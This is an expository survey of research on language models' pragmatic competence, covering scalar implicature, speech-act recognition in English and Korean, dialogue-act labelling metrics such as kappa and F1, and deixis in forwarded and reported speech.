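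In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) used language models as a measuring tool, rather than testing them, to study what people infer when a speaker chooses a weaker word over a stronger one. People infer "not all" from "some" more readily than "not excellent" from "good", and the rate also varies between sentences. The team used models to estimate how strongly a reader would expect the stronger word in a given context. The more expected it was, the more often people inferred that it did not apply. To explain differences between word pairs, the team had to measure how expected the stronger meaning was in any wording, not just how expected one particular word was. This suggests that listeners compare what was said with other ideas the speaker might have expressed.

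### Testing "some" and "all"

Logical and pragmatic readings can conflict in natural language inference, so *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives each sentence pair two answer keys, one for each reading. For "some" followed by "not all", the logical answer is "neither" and the pragmatic answer is "follows". For "some" followed by "all", the logical answer is still "neither", but the pragmatic answer is "contradicts". Researchers can then tell from a model's answers which reading it uses, without having to call either reading wrong.

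The IMPPRES dataset has more than 25,000 sentence pairs about implicature and presupposition, which a program generated from templates. The scalar part covers six kinds of scale, including "some" and "all", "or" and "and", and "good" and "excellent". Each set of 12 pairs has six that test the implicature and six controls, such as "all" against "none", which are contradictions with or without the implicature.

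A version of BERT trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of inference questions, passed the controls. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic reading, 36% matched the logical reading, and 9% matched neither. It drew the pragmatic inference less often when the sentences contained a negation. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with pairs of adjectives such as "good" and "excellent". A model that doesn't distinguish "good" from "excellent" cannot infer "not excellent" from "good", so only the "some" and "all" results provide much evidence about implicature.

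BERT probably did not learn the inference from MultiNLI. Three specialists checked 200 MultiNLI questions, and at least two of them agreed on only three implicatures, none of which depended on words such as "some". Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the inference from ordinary text, whose writers assume that readers can make such inferences.

A model that has learned to infer "not all" from "some" should be able to drop the inference when the speaker takes it back. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 271 implicatures and a cancellation for each. In a recorded telephone conversation, one speaker says, "Some places nail them for tax," which suggests that not all places do. The researchers cancelled this implicature by adding, "I think they *all* do that now."

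The test compared the probability a model assigned to an implied statement before and after a second sentence that cancels the implicature. A model counts as recognizing the implicature if it first rates the statement as more likely true than false, and as recognizing the cancellation if the probability then falls. Any fall counts, even from 0.90 to 0.89, so passing is weak evidence that the model has changed its interpretation, while failing is stronger evidence that it has not.

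The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing scalar implicatures. But models struggled to beat chance on other implicatures from the same kind of telephone conversation, such as "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the speakers golf near home. Cancellation, where a speaker takes back something implied, was also hardest for models in naturally occurring exchanges. Qwen 3 32B in its reasoning mode did worse than people even when the second sentence explicitly denied what the first had implied.

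In many cases, models also judged the implied statement true when the researchers removed the context or the speaker's words. For example, "Not all places tax them" is a sensible guess even without knowing what the speaker said. Recognition scores, including those that match people's, are therefore weaker evidence that models recover what a speaker implies.

### When more reasoning makes models more literal

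Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that many models cancel the inference from "some" to "not all" even when the speaker says nothing to prompt it. They gave models a sentence such as "Some boys play", asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, and varied only how much reasoning the model wrote before answering.

Of 40 open models, 30 interpreted "some", "or" or both significantly more literally when they reasoned more. Qwen3-32B answered "not all" 51 percentage points less often with full reasoning than with none. For GPT-5, the drop from minimal to high effort was 21 points. Reasoning instead made both DeepSeek-V4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to infer "not all", although Claude's result reversed when the question offered three options instead of yes and no.

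The team also cut off the reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" 37 points more often with up to 128 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the small pieces into which models divide text), but 22 points less often with 1,024. The longer reasoning typically included "not all" early on but later ruled it out because "some" is also true when "all" is. When the team took the answer after the first 128 tokens, two small models recovered the implicature and did no worse on literal questions.

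The same reasoning helped with indirect answers. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on Circa, and none of the 14 models that the team tested there became significantly worse. With more reasoning, a model can find the connection between "I have to work" and the party, but it may also arrive at the textbook definition of "some". This helps explain why chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score on the exchanges that Ruis and colleagues used, even though reasoning makes other models more literal. Of the exchanges that they sorted by type, 94 depended on the particular situation and only 47 were of the "some, so not all" kind, so a single average can hide a gain on one kind and a loss on the other.

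Kou and colleagues measured interpretation, and a literal answer is not always an error. If a lawyer asks whether "some of the payments were late" rules out all of them being late, the right answer is no. But the researchers asked what the speaker believes, which is closer to what a friend would want to know. Their results are also compatible with GPT-5.4's human-level recognition of scalar implicatures, because that test used sentences from real conversations, while "Some boys play" has no context. A model can become more literal with more effort and still match people on other sentences.

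A 2025 conference abstract, *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, claims more broadly that newer models have become worse at pragmatics. In its first experiment, models were told to interpret sentences either pragmatically or literally and judge whether they were true. Someone who understands "some" as "some but not all" will call "Some elephants are mammals" false, while a literal reader will call it true. Switching to the literal instruction lowered the share of "false" answers by about 7% for people, 3% for GPT-3.5, 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-4.1.

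According to the abstract, GPT-3.5 was the most competent. But a small change can mean that a model always interprets sentences literally or always interprets them pragmatically, and these are different faults. In the second experiment, which made the stronger word relevant to the conversation, GPT-4.1 improved by 24.6% and GPT-3.5 by only about 3%. According to the discussion, GPT-4o succeeded in that experiment, but the results show no significant effect for it. The abstract is poor evidence of a decline because the differences are so small and there are no item counts. The experiment by Kou and colleagues is more informative because it varies the amount of reasoning within the same model.

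### What each stage of training adds

Ruis and colleagues found that base models scored close to chance, but Yu and colleagues found that newer base models scored up to 75.5% on the same data. The newer models had trained on far more text, some of which may have resembled instructions or even included the published exchanges. Either way, a model no longer needs instruction tuning to score well above chance on this task.

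Yu and colleagues also thought that a yes-or-no choice was too simple. Each item in their dataset, ALTPRAG, has two replies that mean roughly the same thing but have a different effect. For example, when one colleague asks another, "Are you going to the gym?", the second might say, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second jokes about the speaker's routine. A model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

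GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each item appears twice, once for each reply. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers out of ten against the reference explanations and also chose the better of two models' answers.

The researchers compared open models before instruction tuning (base models) and after each of its two parts. The first part is supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The second is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to train the model to favour the one raters preferred. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored around 6 out of 10. Models that had completed both parts of tuning generally scored 8 or more.

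In direct comparisons, the fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B beat its base version 73% of the time, and the preference-trained version beat the fine-tuned one 80% of the time. The base version of OLMo-2-32B, however, beat the fine-tuned version 57% of the time, but lost to the preference-trained one 86% of the time.

GPT-4.1 also gave a reason for each choice. After fine-tuning, models won mostly because they identified the speaker's goal better. Preference training improved this further, and more of the wins came from explaining social matters such as roles and politeness. Two people who rated a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4.1. But ALTPRAG requires a model to write a good paragraph, and fine-tuning and preference training both train models to write responses that raters like. So some of the improvement may be in explaining an interpretation that the base model had already reached. The yes-or-no test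 avoids this problem, though it demands much less of the model.

Some models train on only about as much language as a child hears. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) gave eight of them 2,250 questions, each with one cooperative answer and one that breaks a maxim. For example, the cooperative answer to "How do you prefer your tea?" is "With milk," and the other is "In a cup." A model is right if it gives the cooperative answer the higher probability, averaged per token so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage.

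The questions extend a 1996 test in which eight children aged about six or seven heard 25 short conversations and picked out the puppet that gave the silly answer. The researchers also tested OLMo-1B, a larger model that trained on 3 trillion tokens. Chance is 0.50 throughout:

| What the cooperative answer does | Models trained on under 10 million words | Models trained on under 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
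|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Avoids redundant information | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Is truthful | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Is relevant | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Is polite | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The smallest models performed at chance on how much information to give, the expectation that lets a listener infer "not all" from "some". More training text helped most with this expectation. OLMo-1B outscored the children on both kinds of informativeness but did much worse on politeness.

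The models' results are only loosely comparable with the children's. Each type of answer came up in only five of the conversations used to test the children. The children also had to pick the odd answer, whereas the models' scores depend on how probable each answer is. "In a cup" is a common phrase, which may raise its probability whatever the question. The test measures whether a model favours cooperative answers, but not whether it understands why a speaker has given an uncooperative one.

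### Reasoning about what the speaker could have said

In Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker implies by noticing a broken maxim and looking for an explanation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) turns this account into a program that uses a language model at each step. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song."

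The program first prompts the language model to identify the maxims Betsy's reply breaks. It then picks the most plausible violation, here that she said too little, and prompts the model to generate four things she might have meant. Finally, it matches each of these to one of the answer options and picks the option with the most matches. The correct option is that the performance was dull.

This was more accurate than asking the model directly for the answer, but mainly for the weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B. It did not clearly help GPT-4o. The models were good at suggesting interpretations, which people rated about as natural as ones the researchers had written. They were poor at identifying broken maxims. GPT-3.5-turbo marked almost every maxim as broken in almost every reply, while people did so much less often.

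When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the maxims and kept only the suggested interpretations, the program still did better than asking the model directly. They cautiously suggest that a system may not need to check maxims if it can generate good interpretations in context. Grice also allowed hearers to rely on intuition.

Park and colleagues' method, PragReST, trains a model to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. For example, if Betsy had enjoyed the performance, she would probably have said so. The rational speech act model makes the same comparison with numbers.

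The model writes its own training material, which consists of short situations with questions and answers, and discards the half in which it has the least confidence. It then answers the remaining questions with instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. The researchers keep the answers that the model grades as correct and train it to give them without those instructions. Finally, they train the model on the questions again, rewarding it when it grades its own answer as correct. The model's grades matched those of human reviewers on 80 of 100 answers.

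To test whether the comparison itself helped, Park and colleagues trained another version in the same way but with general instructions to think about the speaker's meaning. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the yes-or-no exchanges, the items by Hu and colleagues, and a test of metonymy, in which a speaker names one thing to refer to something associated with it, such as a capital city for its government.

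| Test | Before training | General instructions | Comparison with alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no exchanges | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Items by Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Metonymy | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full method brought the model to about the human average on all three. Some of the gain came from practice alone, since the general instructions helped too. The extra benefit of comparing alternatives is clearest for metonymy. On the yes-or-no exchanges, it is small enough to be due to chance, and the full training averaged 85.1% when the researchers repeated it three times.

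The training also changed the kinds of mistakes the Qwen3 models made on the items by Hu and colleagues. Errors in which a model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal interpretations fell from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences did not become less common. Considering what else Betsy could have said helps a model find an implied meaning, but it can also lead the model to infer something she didn't imply.

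Training models to reason made them less literal in PragReST, but having them reason for longer made many models more literal in the experiment by Kou and colleagues. The results may differ because considering why a speaker didn't say "all" leads to the inference "not all", while checking whether "some" would still be true if "all" were leads to the literal reading. PragReST trains models to do the first, but Park and colleagues do not report separate results for "some", so it is unclear whether their training would stop a model's reasoning from leading it to reject "not all".

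## Can models tell which act an utterance performs?

When B answers the invitation with "I have an exam," A needs to recognize that B is declining, because A would reply differently to a complaint about exams or a request for another date. Researchers test whether models can recognize the act by asking them to name it or to explain what the speaker wants. Naming the act requires a list of acts to choose from, and the best-known list is Searle's.

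### Searle's five classes

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted speech acts mainly by their point, such as getting someone to do something. He complained that Austin's earlier classes followed no consistent principle, so that a verb such as "describe" belonged to two of them. His own classes are:

| Class | What the speaker does | Example | State of mind expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
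| Representative | Commits to something being true | "It's raining." | Belief |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Please pass the salt." | Desire |
| Commissive | Commits to doing something | "I'll bring the sandwiches." | Intention |
| Expressive | Expresses a feeling about something | "Sorry for stepping on your toe." | Varies, here regret |
| Declaration | Makes something the case by saying it | "You're fired." | None |

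The classes also differ in how the words relate to the world. Searle borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't. Representatives are like the detective's list, because the words should match the world. Directives and commissives are like the shopper's, because someone has to make the world match the words. An apology for stepping on someone's toe does neither, since the speaker takes it for granted that he stepped on it. A successful declaration makes the world match the words by being uttered.

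Some acts belong to two classes. An umpire who calls a player out makes a claim that may be false, but the call also puts the player out for the purposes of the game. A single class can also contain different acts. A general who asks a private to clean a room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks a general can only be making a request or a suggestion. Both are directives, so a model could name the class correctly without knowing who may give orders to whom.

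Researchers who label whole conversations usually want finer categories, which they call dialogue acts. These include ways of keeping a conversation going, such as saying "uh-huh" to show that one is listening. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) applies ten labels from the DAMSL scheme to messages between AI agents. The labels distinguish requests for information from requests for other actions, and new claims from repeated ones. *DRInQ* (2026), a test in which the same question appears in different contexts, keeps four of Searle's classes but divides them into 23 verbs, because a speaker can use a question to insult, warn or invite.

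### From a question to a request

"Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about the hearer's ability, but at dinner it is normally a request. Searle described such cases as ones in which a speaker means what the sentence says and also means something more. His explanation starts from the conditions for making a request, which a University of Mosul course handout, *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), summarizes:

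- **Preparatory condition:** the hearer is able to do the thing.
- **Sincerity condition:** the speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- **Propositional content condition:** the speaker is talking about a future action by the hearer.
- **Essential condition:** the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

The hearer can then get from the question to the request roughly as follows:

1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer can pass the salt.
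2. The speaker is presumably cooperating, so the question has a purpose.
3. Nothing suggests that the speaker is curious about the hearer's abilities, and the answer is obviously yes.
4. So the speaker probably means something beyond the question.
5. A request for the salt would require the hearer to be able to pass it, which is exactly what the speaker asked about.
6. People at dinner often want salt.
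7. Without a better explanation, the speaker is probably requesting the salt.

If a physiotherapist asks a patient with an injured arm the same question, the third step fails and the utterance may be only a question.

The conditions also help explain which other sentences can work as requests. A speaker can make a request by stating the sincerity condition, as in "I want you to pass the salt." But "Do I want you to pass the salt?" doesn't work, because speakers normally know what they want and have no reason to ask.

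The conditions don't explain why some wordings sound much more natural than others. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) distinguished conventions of means from conventions of form. Asking about ability is a conventional means of making a request in English. "Can you…" is a conventional form for doing so, "Are you able to…" is less conventional, and "Is it the case that you at present have the ability to…" is not conventional at all. Speakers can easily add "please" to the most conventional forms, as in "Can you please pass the salt?", but not to the least conventional ones.

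A hint such as "It's cold in here" has no such wording. The speaker may want someone to close a window, turn up the heating or fetch a coat, or may just be complaining. In Clark's example, "This soup needs salt" works as a request if both people know that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup and that the salt is near the hearer. A model could learn from ordinary text that "Can you…" usually introduces a request, without following anything like Searle's steps, so hints are a better test of whether it can use the context.

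### Naming the act or explaining the intention

In a labelling test, the model receives an utterance, often with the lines before it, and chooses from a list such as "request", "suggestion" and "complaint". In an intention test, it chooses or writes an explanation such as "She wants him to close the window."

As with questions about Grice's maxims, a model can understand the speaker but choose the wrong label, or correctly choose "directive" but think the speaker wants a blanket rather than the window closed. A hearer can close the window without deciding what kind of act the speaker performed, so labelling may require a step that ordinary conversation does not.

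### Indirect speech acts in Korean

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, used both kinds of question. They wrote 240 items in 120 pairs, with the same statement in two contexts. In one context the speaker is simply giving information, and in the other the speaker is also doing something else. There are 40 pairs for each of three indirect acts:

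- **Directive:** A wife getting ready to go out asks about the weather, and her husband replies, "It's nice outside." In the other context, she says it to him when he has been lying on the sofa, to suggest going out.
- **Commissive:** A mother says, "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak," either because her daughter asked what they were having or because her daughter said she wanted beef. In the latter case, the correct answer is that she is making a promise.
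- **Expressive:** "Cheolsu is a chef" either answers a question about his job or praises the food at his housewarming.

Each multiple-choice item listed four acts: the correct one, the one that the statement performed in the other context, and two chosen at random. Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 each answered every item three times. For comparison, 52 South Koreans aged 20 to 30 who had not studied linguistics took the same test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

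| | All items | Direct | Indirect | Indirect directives | Indirect commissives | Indirect expressives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 72 | 69 | 75 | 63 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 85 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-large | 70 | 84 | 56 | 38 | 54 | 75 |
| Mistral-medium | 67 | 88 | 46 | 25 | 48 | 65 |
| Mistral-small | 66 | 84 | 47 | 38 | 46 | 58 |
| Solar-10.7B | 65 | 84 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 66 |
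| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64 | 81 | 47 | 23 | 53 | 65 |
| T3Q-ko-solar | 60 | 79 | 41 | 20 | 43 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 64 | 37 | 19 | 40 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 68 | 31 | 26 | 21 | 45 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 52 | 29 | 14 | 25 | 47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34 | 42 | 26 | 18 | 23 | 36 |
| People | 78 | 75 | 80 | 72 | 77 | 91 |

The table omits GPT-4's scores for the three indirect acts because the published figures are identical to Mistral-small's and inconsistent with GPT-4's total for indirect items.

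Koo and colleagues conclude that Claude 3 Opus had a clear advantage, but its overall lead over GPT-4 was only about half a percentage point. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher on direct items, where the speaker meant only the literal act, and Opus scored 17 points higher on indirect items, where the speaker meant more. A model that always chose the literal act would score 100% on direct items and 0% on indirect ones. Seven of the models did better than people on direct items and much worse on indirect ones, which suggests that they tended to choose the literal answer. A test containing only indirect items would have made Opus look far better than GPT-4, even though part of the gap came from Opus choosing the indirect act more readily.

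All the models with usable scores did best on expressives. Koo and colleagues attribute this to idioms, such as calling food "honey-flavoured" to say it is delicious. A model can learn what an idiom means without working out what a particular speaker is doing with it. People and nearly all the models did worst on directives, especially when the speaker stated a fact rather than an opinion. But when someone pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold," 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized a request.

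But when a restaurant employee told customers waiting outside, "It's sold out," all 52 native Korean speakers and every model chose "providing information". The keyed answer was that the employee was suggesting they go elsewhere, so the key is probably wrong. Other items are also debatable. The mother may have planned the beef before her daughter asked for it, in which case she is giving good news rather than making a promise. Overall, 22% of people's answers differed from the key, so a model's score partly reflects how closely its judgements match the researchers'.

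In the open-ended part, four of the models described the speaker's intention in their own words. Three people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3 Opus received 90.4, Solar 86.2, GPT-3.5 78.9 and Llama 3 75.6, the same order as on the multiple-choice part. The abstract gives Opus 65%, which doesn't match the paper's results table.

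These scores are much higher than the multiple-choice ones, but they measure something different. Raters gave an answer 3 out of 5 if it got the literal meaning or the intention right, but not both. A model could therefore miss every indirect act and still receive more than half the marks. There is no human score for this part. Some problems also had little to do with speech acts. For example, Llama 3 answered an average of 185 of the 240 Korean questions in English.

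For 11 of the models, Koo and colleagues compared the multiple-choice results with scores on an implicature test developed by some of the same researchers. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.73 for indirect acts and 0.31 for direct ones. The stronger correlation for indirect acts fits Searle's account, in which a hearer recognizes an indirect act partly by Gricean reasoning, although general differences in ability between the models could also produce such a correlation.

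*Pragmatic Competence Without Embodiment?*, a 2026 preprint, also reports that a model did worse than people at recognizing indirect acts. Its abstract describes 60 items but does not name the model or give scores, so it adds little to the Korean results.

### Agreement by chance

Labelling tests usually compare a model's labels with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of utterances on which they agree, but this can be high even if they rarely agree on the less common acts. Suppose two labellers each call 80 of 100 utterances statements and 20 requests:

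| | Second labeller: statement | Second labeller: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: statement | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First labeller: request | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80% of the utterances. But if each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would have used the label "statement" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the utterances and "request" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, agreeing on 68% by chance.

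Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labellers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, or about 0.38. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, but kappa's chance level depends on how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The value is low because the second labeller confirmed only 10 of the 20 requests that the first had found.

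Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are used. If both labellers had used each label half the time and still agreed on 80% of the utterances, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Comparing kappas from conversations with very different mixtures of acts is therefore risky. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. The people and models who labelled "It's sold out" all chose the same label, but the key had a different one.

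Real conversations often contain far more of some speech acts than others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) classifies about 62% of Claude Haiku's speech acts and 59% of GPT-4o mini's as assertive, another name for representative, and only 8% and 5% as directive. A program that labeled every speech act assertive would be right about 60% of the time but would identify no requests.

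Researchers therefore often report an F1 score for each label. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of the real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labelled all 100 utterances in the example as statements, its accuracy against the first labeller's answers would be 80%. Its F1 would be 0.89 for statements and 0 for requests. Its macro-F1, the plain average across labels, would be 0.44, and its kappa would be 0.

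### Labelling whole conversations

Models can agree closely with people when given clear definitions and a manageable set of labels. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), GPT-4o and two native English speakers labelled 105 turns using a new set of dialogue acts, which the model could not have memorized. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.82 with one speaker and 0.77 with the other.

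Results for individual labels can be much less even. *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a basic prompt and varied how many earlier turns of the conversation it saw. These are the F1 scores for four things a tutor might be doing:

| Earlier turns shown | Confirmation | Correction | Hint | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
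| 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Showing the model the student's previous turn helped most with confirmations, presumably because without it, it is hard to tell what a tutor is confirming. But the model did worse on questions and hardly recognized hints. Tutors can give a hint by asking a question, so the two labels may be hard to separate. In a later phase, the best combination of definitions and context produced 80% correct labels and an F1 of 0.81. This F1 is an average that gives more weight to common labels, so it doesn't show whether the model had learned to recognize hints.

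Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task in *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*. They recorded 33 assessments of patients' memory and thinking and labelled 8,250 utterances with 56 dialogue acts. The utterances averaged about five words, so a model often had to rely on the surrounding conversation.

The best accuracy was 48.0%, from Qwen3-30B after training on instructions and dialogues from outside the clinic. The best macro-F1 was just 0.207, from Mistral3-24B with worked examples in the prompt. The extra training raised Qwen's best accuracy from 43.9% but lowered its best macro-F1. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's best accuracy from 29.2% to 33.7% but lowered its best macro-F1 from 0.135 to 0.102. This suggests that the models got better at recognizing common acts but worse at recognizing rare ones. They were much better at telling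 statements, questions and feedback apart than at separating the finer acts within those groups.

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Three annotators agreed well on negative answers (average pairwise kappa 0.86) but poorly on "defending/explanation" (0.20), so Arumugam and colleagues treat a model's errors on such labels as disagreement with their scheme rather than as clear mistakes. Consistent labelling is hard even in their short table of examples, where "Have you seen audiology?" is listed as a wh-question (one that begins with a word such as "what" or "where"), although it is a yes-or-no question. The next two lines are a patient's "No" and a companion's "Yeah", and the "Yeah" is labelled an acknowledgement. If the lines come from one exchange, the companion may be correcting the patient, which a clinician would want to know.

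Identifying speech acts tends to be harder when there are more labels to choose from. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), small models trained for classification scored 98% with 9 labels, 85% with 52 and 68% with 78. The conversations also differed, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it changes the labels while keeping the same model and kind of dialogue. GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of about 0.6 with six labels, including "question" and "why". Removing "why" raised its average F1 to between 0.76 and 0.78. The two labels overlapped, since someone who asks why is also asking a question, so the improvement came from dropping a difficult distinction.

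Schemes can also put the same act in different classes. Searle counts a question as a directive because the speaker is trying to get the hearer to say something, but many dialogue schemes give questions their own class. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) uses a scheme that classifies accepting or rejecting an offer as a directive, so "Yes, I'd love to join you for dinner!" counts as one. By Searle's definitions it looks more like a commissive, since the speaker is agreeing to come. B's refusal of the picnic would raise the same problem, so a model that understood B perfectly could be marked right under one scheme and wrong under another.

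A single label also leaves out the other acts a speaker performs with the same words. Clark's example is a parent who asks, "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" The parent is asking a question, asserting that the child has forgotten, saying that she wants the room clean, requesting that the child clean it, and perhaps scolding the child. Hearers may respond to more than one act. In an experiment Clark cites, a researcher asked 61 students whether they could tell her the time, and 31 answered both the question and the request, as in "Yes, I can. It's six."

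Some researchers give an utterance several labels, since it can perform more than one act. In the messages between AI agents, the example of accepting a request is also labelled a commitment, and the example of rejecting one is also an instruction. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) uses a classifier that lists every act it finds in a reply. Koo and colleagues allowed only one answer, although on Searle's account someone who makes an indirect request also performs the literal act. The restaurant employee was certainly providing information, and may also have been suggesting that the customers leave.

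## Can models work out what "here", "that one" and "tomorrow" refer to?

Before B can answer A's invitation, B has to know which day A means by "tomorrow". The rules for most deictic words are simple enough that a hearer can apply them in three steps:

1. Identify who is speaking, to whom, where and when.
2. Match each deictic word to one of these. "I" is the speaker, "you" is the addressee, "here" is the place of speaking, and "tomorrow" is the day after the day of speaking.
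3. Check whether the speaker is passing on someone else's words. If the speaker quotes or forwards the exact words, go back to the original speaker, addressee, place and time. If the speaker reports them in a new sentence, normally use the reporter's own.

### A forwarded message

On Monday, Ana texts Ben, "Call me tomorrow." On Wednesday, Ben forwards the text to Cleo. In the forwarded text, "me" still refers to Ana and "tomorrow" still refers to Tuesday, because Ana wrote it on Monday. If Ben had typed the same words to Cleo himself, he would have been asking her to call him on Thursday.

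A test item could describe these events and ask, "Who wanted a phone call, and on which day?"

| Option | How a model could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| Ana, on Tuesday | Correct answer |
| Ana, on Thursday | Counts "tomorrow" from the day of forwarding |
| Ana, on Wednesday | Assumes Ana meant the day on which Cleo received the text |
| Ben, on Tuesday | Takes "me" to be the person who forwarded the text |
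| Ben, on Thursday | Treats the text as if Ben had written it on Wednesday |

The question has to be about what Ana wanted. Cleo may well conclude that Ben would like her to call Ana now, but that inference is about why he forwarded the text, not what "tomorrow" refers to. The item also has to give the day Ana wrote the text, because otherwise the right answer is that nobody can tell which day she meant.

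Reported speech makes it harder to choose a correct answer. Suppose that on Wednesday Ben tells Cleo, "Ana said on Monday that I should call her tomorrow." By the standard rule, "tomorrow" means Thursday, but many English speakers also accept Tuesday. Anderson (2019), in *Tomorrow isn't always a day away*, gives the example "Last week, UPS said that the package would be delivered tomorrow." A speaker could continue with "I hope it arrives on time!" or with "But it never showed up!"

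Anderson showed 72 American English speakers three-panel comic strips and had them rate captions for the last panel from 1 to 7. In one strip, Kate promises on Friday to water Kevin's plants the following day, but doesn't. The caption explains that Kevin is angry because Kate said she would water them "tomorrow", which makes sense only if "tomorrow" means Saturday, the day after her promise. Captions that used "tomorrow" this way averaged 5.3, those with "the next day" averaged 6.4, and those that named the wrong day averaged 2.9. A small group of participants rated the "tomorrow" captions very low. Anderson had excluded 50 people who barely distinguished true captions from false ones, so the averages describe fairly careful readers. An item writer who accepts only Thursday in Ben's report would mark a common American reading wrong.

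Other languages have different rules. Anderson cites a Korean question, asked on 8 January, about who Mary said a week ago would leave "tomorrow". The word "tomorrow" can mean 2 January, the day after Mary spoke, or 9 January, the day after the question was asked.

### Reference within a text

Tests of deixis often include words that refer to something earlier in the text, which is a different problem. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, illustrate this with "John told Bill that he should get promoted." Here "he" probably means Bill if John is modest and John himself if John is arrogant. A reader can decide from what the text says about the two men, without knowing who is telling the story. If "I" replaces "he", it refers to the storyteller whatever John is like, so the background about the two men is irrelevant and may be misleading.

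One way to check an item is to change the speaker, place or day and see whether the correct answer changes. It changes for the forwarded message, but mostly stays the same for many of the dialogues in *GRICE*, a dataset that Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2021) generated with a program.

The program first creates a small imaginary world by putting objects and people in rooms. It builds each turn of a conversation by choosing a topic, a type of question and answer, a sentence template, and names to fill the template. It keeps track of the things and places the speakers have mentioned and refers to them later with words such as "there" and "them". It also shortens follow-up questions, so "What about the apples?" can stand for "Where are the apples?"

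In one dialogue, Alice asks Bob about some apples, and he mentions a basket in the dining room. She later asks, "Did you put them there?" and he replies, "I was in the kitchen." A reader has to connect "them" with the apples, "there" with the dining room and "you" with Bob, and then infer that he didn't put them there. But "there" would still mean the dining room even if they were talking in another city a week later. Only "you" and "I" depend on who is speaking, and the names in front of the lines show who that is.

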